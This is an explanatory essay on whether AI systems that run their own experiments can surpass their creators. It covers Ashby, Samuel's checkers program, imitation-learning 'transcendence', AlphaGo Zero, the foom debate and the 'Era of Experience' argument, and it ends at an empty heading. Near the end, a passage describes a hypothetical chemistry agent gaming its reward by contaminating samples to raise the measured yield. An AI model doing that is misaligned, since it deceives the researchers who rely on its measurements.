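# Can AI systems that gather their own empirical data exceed their creators' technical ability?

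## What the question asks and where it came from

Some AI systems now choose an experiment, have it run, read the result and choose the next one, a part of scientific work that people used to do alone. The question is whether such a system can become better at a technical task than the people who built it. Mathematicians and engineers argued over this in the 1950s, long before these systems existed, mostly using board games as their example. The question has come back because the answer affects how far and how fast we should expect AI to improve.

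In a hypothetical case, ten chemists and programmers build a system to improve one reaction. Their own best recipe turns 60% of the starting material into the product they want. They connect a planning program to a robot that mixes reagents and let it plan and run 500 trials on its own. The program tries a solvent that nobody on the team would have picked and gets a poor yield. It raises the temperature, gets a better yield, and after some weeks reaches a recipe that yields 80%.

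The *creators* are the people who built the system, here the ten. *Technical ability* means skill at producing working results in science or engineering, and it is judged by those results. The 80% recipe counts if another chemist follows it and also gets 80%. A fluent essay about solvents or a perfect score on an exam that rewards recall would not count.

It also matters where the system got its knowledge. If the team had trained the program only on a file of 50,000 published reactions, it would have learned from a *fixed dataset*, which people collect before training and the system cannot add to. In *self-play*, a program learns from games it plays against itself under rules it has been given. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, became stronger than any human player this way. *Self-collected data* are observations of something not fully known in advance, which the system obtains through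 actions or measurements it chose. The yields of the 500 trials are an example. A self-play program also produces its own experience, but it can work out who won each game from the rules it already has, while the chemists' program can find out a yield only if someone runs the reaction and measures it.

A *closed loop* is a cycle in which a system designs an experiment, receives the result and uses it to design the next one. The chemists' system runs a closed loop. A robot that works through 500 conditions the chemists listed beforehand collects just as much data, but without a closed loop.

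### Better than whom, and at what

"The system exceeded its creators" can mean at least four things. It can mean that the system did better than an individual designer, such as the programmer who wrote the planner. This is a weak claim, since that programmer may know little chemistry, just as many people who play chess badly have written chess programs. It can mean that the system did better than the whole team could by pooling its knowledge. It can mean that the system did better than the best experts in the field, most of whom had no part in the project. Some of them might have reached 85% with the same robot and the same 500 trials. Or it can mean that the system did better than the best published result.

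Beating a published result is not always the hardest of these, although it sounds like it. A record can stand because nobody has tried hard to break it, or because the companies that broke it keep their methods secret. So a system could set a record and still do worse than a good specialist would after a month on the problem.

The answer also depends on how many tasks the system does better than its creators. The invented program beat its makers at one reaction, just as a pocket calculator beats its designers at long division without being a better engineer. A working chemist also decides which reactions are worth improving, notices when a reagent has degraded, works out why a solvent helps, and applies what she learned to different problems. To exceed its creators across a field, a system would have to do better than they do at most of these tasks.

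### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The classic reason for thinking that AI systems cannot exceed their creators' technical ability comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If that holds for every computer, a machine can do only what its maker can do, though perhaps faster.

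Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave two replies. One was that machines often surprised him, because he would estimate roughly what a machine should do, get it wrong, and learn something from the result. He thought that people who deny a machine can surprise anyone wrongly assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. His reply shows that programmers can learn things from a machine that they had not worked out themselves. But these surprises are still consequences of what the programmer put in, so they don't show that the machine gained any new information from outside.

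Turing went further in his other reply. He granted that when a person puts an idea into a machine, the machine will respond a little and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He then compared the machine to an atomic pile, in which the disturbance caused by an entering neutron dies away if the pile is below a critical size and grows if it is above it. He asked whether a machine could be made above the critical size for ideas, and proposed building something like a child's mind and teaching it. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine. Turing offered this as a conjecture and said he had no convincing proof.

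### Ashby's question

The idea that a machine might beat its maker at a game was already circulating in 1950. A Scientific American article from that year, since reissued as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, acknowledged that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), posed the question more sharply in his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?"

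Ashby wanted to know whether a machine could show more *design* than its designer had put into it. He did not count a win by brute calculation, because a machine that wins only by examining more moves per second is just carrying out its designer's plan faster than the designer could. According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, the old Argument from Design for the existence of God depends on the supposedly self-evident truth that no made thing can contain more design than its maker gave it. Ashby argued that a machine can, if its designer arranges for it to use information from its own experience. The extra design then comes from the environment, and the engineer and the environment together are the true designer of the finished machine.

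Four years later, Ashby (1956) worked out the mechanism in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, which begins from the claim that finding an answer is a matter of selection. A random source can easily produce candidate answers, and the hard part is throwing away the wrong ones. He then addresses the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, "so it can do no more than he can".

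Ashby replies with an analogy to power. A stoker with a shovel keeps a whole factory running, though a medieval engineer might have sworn that no machine could put out more work than a man put in. Energy is conserved, but the process has two stages, in which the stoker lifts the coal and the burning coal drives the wheels. He wanted selection to work the same way, with a designer making a small selection that sets off a larger one. In his example, someone who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit choice by settling on Green. A secretary then selects the same plumber by finding Green's number in a directory of 50,000, so the one-bit choice leads to a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

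The example shows a little less than Ashby wanted, because the directory already holds Green's number, and the other 14.6 bits came from whoever compiled it. This also makes the argument useful here, because if the output contains more information than the designer supplied, the extra information has a source that we can look for. For a program that works from a fixed dataset, the source is the people who compiled the data, while for the chemists' system it includes the reaction itself.

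Ashby had built a small device, the Homeostat, that worked on this principle. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components, each with a needle, that acted on one another. When the needles strayed from the centre, the machine changed its own connections until they settled, drawing on some 300,000 combinations taken from a table of random numbers. It kept whichever combinations passed this physical test, and Ashby had not foreseen which ones would.

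The Homeostat had no practical use, and Ashby knew that the serious objection to its method was that trials take time. If a problem has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each, a search through every combination has 100^1000 cases and will never finish. If each component can be settled separately, there are only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 cases, and at one per second the search takes a little over a day. Real problems lie between these extremes. Ashby listed several things that help, including earlier knowledge, regularities in nature, and searching in a model instead of in the world. He concluded only that the method might work.

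### Samuel's checkers program

The first well-known program to outplay its author appeared at the end of the 1950s. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had worked on checkers in his spare time for some years. His paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that 8 or 10 hours of machine play were enough for a computer to learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program.

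The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. The score was a weighted sum of terms, each measuring a feature of the board, such as mobility or control of the centre. Samuel fixed the weight of one term, the advantage in pieces, to steer the program towards winning. He supplied 38 other terms, of which the program used 16 at a time, and let the program set their weights and signs. To do this, the program stored its score for a position and compared it with the score it got by looking ahead from its next turn. If the later score was higher, the program gave more weight to the terms that had raised the earlier score, and less weight if it was lower. When a term repeatedly proved useless, the program moved it to the back of a reserve list and replaced it with another.

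For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its own fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program made a drastic and arbitrary change to Alpha's scoring to get it unstuck.

After the first 28 games, its human opponents were calling it a "better-than-average player". It played a good middle game, but its openings were weak, and it could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner. Samuel did not claim that it was near expert strength. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program never lived up to its billing, though the ideas in it were a milestone. In the terms set out above, the program exceeded its individual designer at one task.

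### The quarrel between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, thought this was already enough to refute Lovelace's view. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and his main evidence was checkers programs that learned. He admitted that these programs could consider only a fixed list of factors, but he thought they showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. This worried him more than it pleased him, because a machine that works faster than its makers can follow may do damage before they understand what it is doing.

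Samuel disagreed, although the program was his own. In a reply that *Science* printed in September 1960 (extracts appear in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), he restated the opinion Wiener had attacked, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", barring the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

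We can set aside the part of this dispute about will, because a machine with no will of its own could still find a better recipe. The part about skill is clearer in a magazine article from a few years later. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that by then the program consistently beat Samuel, who attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed. It used no information or technique "unknown or unknowable to man", but it did in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

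If Samuel was right about that, his program won in the way that Ashby had excluded. His own experiments suggest that he was only partly right. In the second series of tests, many of the terms started with the wrong sign, so the program scored good features as bad ones. After 13 or 14 games, its learning procedure had exposed the mistake. Samuel could not have corrected the signs by hand, because he did not know what they should be. Speed made the games possible, but the program ended them with a set of weights that Samuel had never had. Those weights depend only on the rules of checkers and on how the program plays, so a person with unlimited patience could have computed them. The program had taken in nothing about the outside world. In that sense Samuel could still say that he had put everything in himself, and he never accepted Wiener's view. In comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel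 (1981) was still complaining of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel chose a game because its rules are definite and known, so checkers could not settle what a program can do when the rules are unknown. He noted in the 1959 paper that many problems of economic importance don't have definite, known rules. A program could in principle work out the rules as part of its learning, but he called this a complication "which might well be left until later". The chemists in the invented case face that complication, because they don't know the rules that fix the yield and so can't give them to their program.

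### Why forecasters care

The answer matters for forecasting AI progress. Much of what current systems learn comes from text and data that people produced. If human knowledge limits what a system can learn, progress ought to slow as systems approach human level and have less left to learn from people. One proposed way past this limit is for systems to collect their own data, since a system that can run experiments isn't restricted to what people have already found out. Progress would then depend a good deal on how quickly and cheaply the system could run them.

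How much such a cap would matter depends on which "human level" it is set at. No single person knows everything in the chemistry literature, so a system that had learned all of it and could use it might outdo each of its creators without ever running an experiment. A cap at the ability of one designer would therefore stop AI much earlier than a cap at the sum of what humanity has written down.

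## How systems surpass their makers without observing the world

A model that learns only by imitating people can sometimes do better at a task than the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave this effect its name. The people imitated are often not the model's creators.

### How imitation can beat everyone it imitates

Suppose that many players face the same chess position and a model trains on records of what they did. Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the move a player actually made. The penalty is lowest when the model gives each move the average of the probabilities with which the players choose it. With k players, where fᵢ(y|x) is the chance that player i answers position x with move y, the model learns

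f̄(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)) / k

A model that draws its moves at random from the average of the players' move probabilities is in effect picking a player at random in each position and making that player's move. Its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a model with unlimited data and no limit on its form, so a bigger network wouldn't help.

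Changing the *temperature*, a setting that controls how the model picks a move from the probabilities, does help. At temperature 1, the model draws moves in proportion to the probabilities it learned. At a lower temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one, which makes likely moves likelier still. If each player finds the best move 60% of the time and plays each of four bad moves 10% of the time, the model plays the best move 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.7% of the time at 0.25. That share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, although no player manages better than 60%.

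Low temperature therefore works like a vote in which the most popular move wins. The best move can win without a majority, for example if 20% of the players choose it and the others spread themselves over sixteen bad moves at 5% each. But a vote preserves any mistake that most voters share. If 60% of the players fall for the same trap, the model makes that mistake every time and does worse than a player picked at random, who would avoid it 40% of the time.

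Zhang and colleagues also show that a model can surpass even a single expert, if that expert knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. It can also surpass a group whose members are good at different things. If one player is perfect in openings and random in endgames, and another is the reverse, the best move wins the vote in both phases.

To test this, they trained transformers (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) on games from Lichess, a free chess site whose records for January to October 2023 hold about a billion games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. The training text included each game's moves and result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, set to three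 strengths. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

At a temperature of 0.001, the 1,000 and 1,300 models played at a level of about 1,500, well above anyone they had learned from. The 1,500 model did not surpass the players it had learned from. The 1,000 model gained mostly in a small number of positions. Low temperature raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

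Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1,500 model failed because its data were less varied. A player rated 1,000 may play something like a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player. Moves did vary less in the data with higher rating caps. However, the researchers could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle game, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

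A panel of the same players, voting on every move, would probably have played about as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised.

### Choosing the right expert and joining facts together

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an imitator can surpass the people it learns from. Voting is one, which the paper calls *skill denoising*. In *skill selection*, the model takes each answer from people who know the subject, and in *skill generalization*, it combines pieces of knowledge that no one person had all of. Abreu and colleagues tested all three in an invented world, which they made by taking the structure of a large database of facts and replacing the names with fictional ones, so that a model couldn't know any of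 the facts beforehand. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world. Abreu and colleagues then trained small language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete facts.

In the denoising experiment, each expert's errors were random and independent of the other experts' errors. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model got more than 80% right at low temperature. At temperature 1, it stayed close to the experts' level.

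People who don't know a subject tend to pick up the same misconceptions, so real errors are often shared. Selection can still work if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer is the reverse, so each is right 60% of the time across both subjects. If both write equally about both subjects, a model that learns the average is also right 60% of the time. If each writes nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, the model is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time, even without lowering the temperature. The proof that the average can't beat the best expert doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to comment on every question. In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strictly the experts kept to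 what they knew. With enough experts who were strict enough, the model was almost perfectly accurate, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

Generalization was harder. If one expert knows who designed a bridge and another knows where that designer was born, a model that has read both could say where the bridge's designer was born, though neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues showed a model the single facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step questions for which one expert knew both facts. They then asked it two-step questions that combined facts from different experts. It got 34% right, while simple statistical shortcuts would have given about 20%. When they let the model write down the intermediate step (the designer's name), it got more than 60%. They point out that this turns the task back into selection, since some expert knows each step.

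These experiments used small models and artificial text, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to a large commercial system, but the source of the knowledge would be the same. Every correct answer was already in some expert's paragraphs or followed from two of them, so the experts could have matched the model by pooling their knowledge, given enough time. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not capture *skill discovery*.

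### Predicting records that their authors could not explain

People also write down things they don't understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, base an argument on this in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe, who spent years recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records to work out something Brahe had not, that planets move in ellipses, and this discovery helped Isaac Newton towards his theory of gravitation.

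An AI could be trained on texts written up to 1601 and asked to predict every entry in Brahe's journal. Knowing where Mars will be tomorrow would help it predict where he will record it. Training strengthens whatever in the network makes its predictions more accurate, including anything that captures how planets move. This is true even though Brahe never worked out how they move, because he recorded what he saw in the sky. So training a model to predict a person can reward it for knowing more than that person did.

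Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that this is possible in principle. They concede that the language models of early 2025 were "not quite there yet", citing models trained on orbits that fail to apply Newton's mechanics.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report such a failure in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen were almost perfect. They then gave the model some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the force elsewhere. This force depends in a simple way on the two masses and the distance between them, so a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned to predict it quickly.

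The model predicted forces poorly on orbits from our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on forces from 10,000 simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions implied. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so it did not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

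*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see. With 100 positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost exactly and the force only roughly, while with two it did the reverse.

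The networks given more positions also predicted better. Training favors whatever predicts best, and here that was the ellipse. Brahe didn't know that orbits were ellipses, so the Brahe argument still holds. But it doesn't guarantee that a model will reach the law of gravitation, which an engineer could use on problems very different from the orbits in the data. Liu and colleagues got their network to represent forces by limiting it to two positions, and they chose two because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which nobody knew in 1601.

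### Human judgments and measurements of nature

Unlike a file of chess games, which records the moves players thought were best, Brahe's journal records where Mars was. It would be just as useful if every astronomer alive had believed the same wrong theory.

The best-known system trained on data of this kind is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape a protein's chain of amino acids folds into. Finding that shape in a laboratory, usually with X-rays or an electron microscope, can take months or years. Researchers have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since the 1970s. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the archive, together with large databases of protein sequences. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Many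 of its predictions were nearly as accurate as the laboratory measurements, and no other entrant did nearly as well.

Nobody on the AlphaFold team could work out from a list of 300 amino acids where each atom would end up, and the best experts in the field could do so only by measuring it in the laboratory. AlphaFold could predict these positions, so it exceeded its whole team and unaided experts at a real scientific task. A vote among biologists' guesses would not have produced this result, because AlphaFold did not learn from those guesses.

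AlphaFold surpassed its creators at predicting protein structures by learning from a fixed dataset, and it ran no experiments of its own. A system can therefore outdo its creators at a particular task without collecting its own data, as long as someone has already made the right measurements. The dataset still limits which questions the system can answer well. For example, the archive consists mostly of static structures and has much less data on how proteins move, so filling that gap requires new measurements.

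### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

A system can learn through self-play without human examples. Samuel's checkers program did this in part, though Samuel had to specify which features of the board might matter. AlphaGo Zero received only the rules and the positions of the stones. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned.

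The program has a neural network and a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. Before each move, the search tries out 1,600 continuations from the current position. At each step along a continuation, it picks the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates of who will win, taken over the positions the search has reached through that move so far. U is a bonus that starts out large for moves to which the network gives a high probability and shrinks each time the search tries the move.

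Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B only 5%. The search looks at A first because of its large bonus. A few moves deeper, it finds a reply that ruins A and that the network's estimate had not accounted for. A's average drops, and because its bonus has also shrunk, the search turns to B, which holds up. If 1,200 of the 1,600 continuations go through B, the search gives B a probability of 75%. The search has found a better move than the network proposed by applying the network's own estimates to positions that actually follow under the rules.

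The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine who won. Training then changes the network so that its move probabilities p come closer to the search's probabilities π, and its estimate v comes closer to the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In symbols, it reduces

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty that discourages overfitting. In the example, B's probability in the network rises from 5% towards 75%. The next search starts from better proposals and can use its 1,600 continuations to look for something better still. A network trained on its own unchecked proposals would have no reason to improve. Here the rules correct it during the search, by showing where a move leads, and again at the end of the game.

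DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before, by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The program played Go better than its designers, individually or as a team, and, judging by these matches, better than the best players in the world. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later played some previously unknown ones more often.

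Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues wrote that even reliable human data may limit how well systems trained on it can perform, and this comparison supports that claim for Go.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The full program scored 5,185. The network alone, playing whichever move it assigned the highest probability, scored 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the earliest version of AlphaGo in the comparison.

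### What made it possible

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built into the program. They gave it the full rules of Go, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. They also matched the network's design to the grid of the board and built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. The program had to learn everything else about Go.

AlphaGo Zero had rules that specified the exact result of every move, and an exact score at the end of each game. It could also run trials very quickly, playing 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 games a second. If the ten chemists from the invented case had one robot that could run a reaction every hour, day and night, the same number of trials would take about 560 years. Their score, the yield, would also include measurement error.

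In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the result, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, including protein folding. DeepMind's later breakthrough in protein folding relied mainly on the archive of measured structures. No set of rules let a program check exactly, and with little computation, whether it had folded a protein correctly, the way the rules of Go let it determine who won.

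### The argument over what it showed

Yudkowsky had argued for years with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, an event they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson's view, accumulated human knowledge and special-purpose parts from many companies would keep any one system from racing ahead. Yet AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go, and its design was simpler than its predecessor's. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any program rewriting itself.

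Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, but noted that humans had still taken centuries to learn to play it. He suggested that Hanson's side might now reply that the real world contains many "empirical bits", facts that are hard to learn however fast a system thinks. He asked anyone who relied on this to write it down as an explicit assumption and watch for evidence against it.

Part of the contrast between three days and several centuries comes from how quickly the program can play a game. Someone who plays two games a day for 60 years plays about 44,000, so AlphaGo Zero played more than a hundred lifetimes' worth. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay instead compared the program with all human players together. By his rough estimate, humanity has played trillions of games of Go, which would make the program about a million times more efficient. Both comparisons can be right, since most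 of those human games taught only the two people playing. For a laboratory, the number of trials one learner needs is the more worrying figure, because somebody has to pay for each trial.

Hanson replied that he had never claimed we already had all the simple, powerful tools we would ever find. Computers have long had superhuman methods for narrow jobs, such as sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as a good addition to these. He thought a system that could do most of the work in the economy would need a complicated combination of many such tools, so one more tool was little evidence either way. He told the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence.

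Later language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much the same could be said of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, where a simple design and a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs. That counts against Hanson's expectation that broad ability would need a complicated combination of tools. But GPT-3 got its breadth from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can't show that a system could do without human knowledge outside a game, as AlphaGo Zero did within one.

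Other critics focused on how well structured Go is. In *AI versus AI*, Scientific American's 2017 report on the program, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the approach would not work for less well-structured problems, such as understanding language or robotics, where there is no clear objective to optimise. Computers have since become very good with language, but they did so by starting from human text, so his point about self-play mostly holds.

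Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, put the objection more precisely in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?* (2025). He wrote that learning from millions of trials requires fast experiments, and that progress in Go depended on how easy it is to verify a win. He thought mathematics might be next, because a computer can check a proof. A proof checker is one kind of *verifier*, meaning anything that checks a proposed answer. In other fields, the verifier might be a set of software tests or a laboratory measurement. In the method Varoquaux describes, a language model proposes proof steps, the checker rejects the invalid ones, and the model learns from the steps that pass. DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad this way in 2024. Later systems have gone further, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention early signs of AI doing new mathematics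 and outperforming human mathematicians in some ways.

The lesson of Go therefore applies to mathematics as well as games, as Varoquaux expected. Mathematics doesn't test the assumption that Yudkowsky wanted written down, because a proof checker needs no facts about the physical world. A program can learn more than humans know when it has exact rules and a fast verifier. AlphaGo Zero gives much less reason to expect a program to learn as quickly when the rules are unknown and each check takes an hour.

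The chemists could try to get around this by building their own rulebook, a simulator trained on their 50,000 published reactions, and letting the planning program practise in it. Each trial would take very little computing, and the program might well find good recipes that nobody had noticed. But it would look for the recipes that score highest in the simulator, which would favour those whose yield the simulator overestimates. If the simulator wrongly predicts a yield of 95% for some untested solvent, a million more simulated trials will give the same 95%, and the chemists will find out the real yield when they run the reaction.

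## What choosing one's own observations adds

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error in which a program becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. Both think AI systems should get most of their knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), they predicted that systems trained mainly on their own experience would surpass every human in many fields.

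### The Era of Experience argument

The argument concerns *agents*, programs that take actions and observe the results. It has three premises:

1. Human data is running out. Developers have already used most of the data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will.
2. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not in human data, because they lie beyond what people now understand.
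3. Data from an agent's own actions improves as the agent does, while any fixed procedure for generating training data soon has nothing left to teach it.

Silver and Sutton conclude that agents will eventually learn mostly from their own experience, and that this will let them surpass the best human experts in many fields.

To support the second premise, Silver and Sutton imagine training an AI on the expert answers of earlier periods. An AI trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits living in things, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that an AI that can't do the same will only repeat what people already believe.

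Silver and Sutton want an AI's rewards to depend on what actually happened, such as the measured strength of a new material. If experts instead score a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the AI can never learn that an experiment they disliked would have worked. Chemists, for example, would reward their program for the yield a robot measures rather than for recipes that look sensible to them.

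The theorem-proving program AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

### How well the premises hold

Silver and Sutton say that progress from human data is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement of this. The evidence about the supply of text is better. In a 2024 paper, *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people have publicly posted the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable text. They expected developers to start training on all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

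So the first premise is plausible for text. But telescopes, gene sequencers and hospitals produce new records every day, and no AI system chose what they record. A shortage of text gives developers a reason to look for new data, but an AI need not be what collects it.

The second premise is too strong. Kepler found the shape of planetary orbits in records Brahe had already made. Don Swanson, an information scientist, worked only from published papers in 1986. Some reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Hardly anyone had read both groups of papers. Swanson combined their findings to suggest that fish oil might help these patients, although it took a trial to find out whether it did. A small clinical trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped some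 of them.

AlphaProof needed no new facts about the physical world, so it doesn't support this premise very well either. The premise does hold for facts that no existing record bears on, such as the yield from a solvent unlike any in the chemists' file.

The third premise has some experimental support. Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney of DeepMind tested something close to it in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained pairs of identical networks on Atari games. One network in each pair played, and both learned from the same record of its play. The network that only watched usually ended up much worse at the game. The data contained few examples of the moves it would have made, so its errors about those moves could go uncorrected. Letting it play for a small share of the time recovered much of the loss.

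The chemists' program would have the same problem if it practised only in a simulator. When a program runs the recipes it currently predicts will work in the lab, the results correct the predictions it is acting on. A better program may choose more useful experiments, but it still uses the same robot, so each measurement takes as long as before and contains as much error.

Other critics make broader objections. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sans accuses Silver and Sutton of dismissing profound challenges and relying on speculative terms. The accusation seems fair when applied to their claim that today's technology is already a sufficient foundation, since they give no example of an agent making a discovery in a laboratory. Another blogger, futurisold (2025), objects in *Alignment is a Tightrope Walk* that experiments run at the pace of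 the physical world and that even the best simulators rest on assumptions. Silver and Sutton concede the point about pace.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that the plan for rewards in David Silver and Richard Sutton's paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience" leaves a serious problem unsolved, because a capable agent may earn its reward in ways its designers did not want. For instance, a chemistry agent rewarded for a high yield reading could learn to contaminate the sample in a way that raises the reading. Chemists could catch this by having someone else repeat the agent's recipe.

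### What Silver's company has done since

Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. The company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The article adds that many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect much more progress from language models. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, write that its system will have no pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of human text.

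Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and by September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, four of them from DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

Ineffable Intelligence has shown no results so far. *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be*, a page from the forecasting service FutureSearch, lists no paper, benchmark or public demonstration from the company, and reports that Silver expects to have "extremely strong evidence" for the approach by about October 2027. According to the page, the company plans to start with large simulated worlds, in which millions of agents interact under simulated physics, and move to the real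 world later.

Success in those worlds would be evidence that agents can develop broad skills without human data, but it would not show that they can discover unknown facts about nature, because programmers will have written the physics. Sutton has founded a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator and that synthetic data is "a big mistake".

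### How many observations a learner can save

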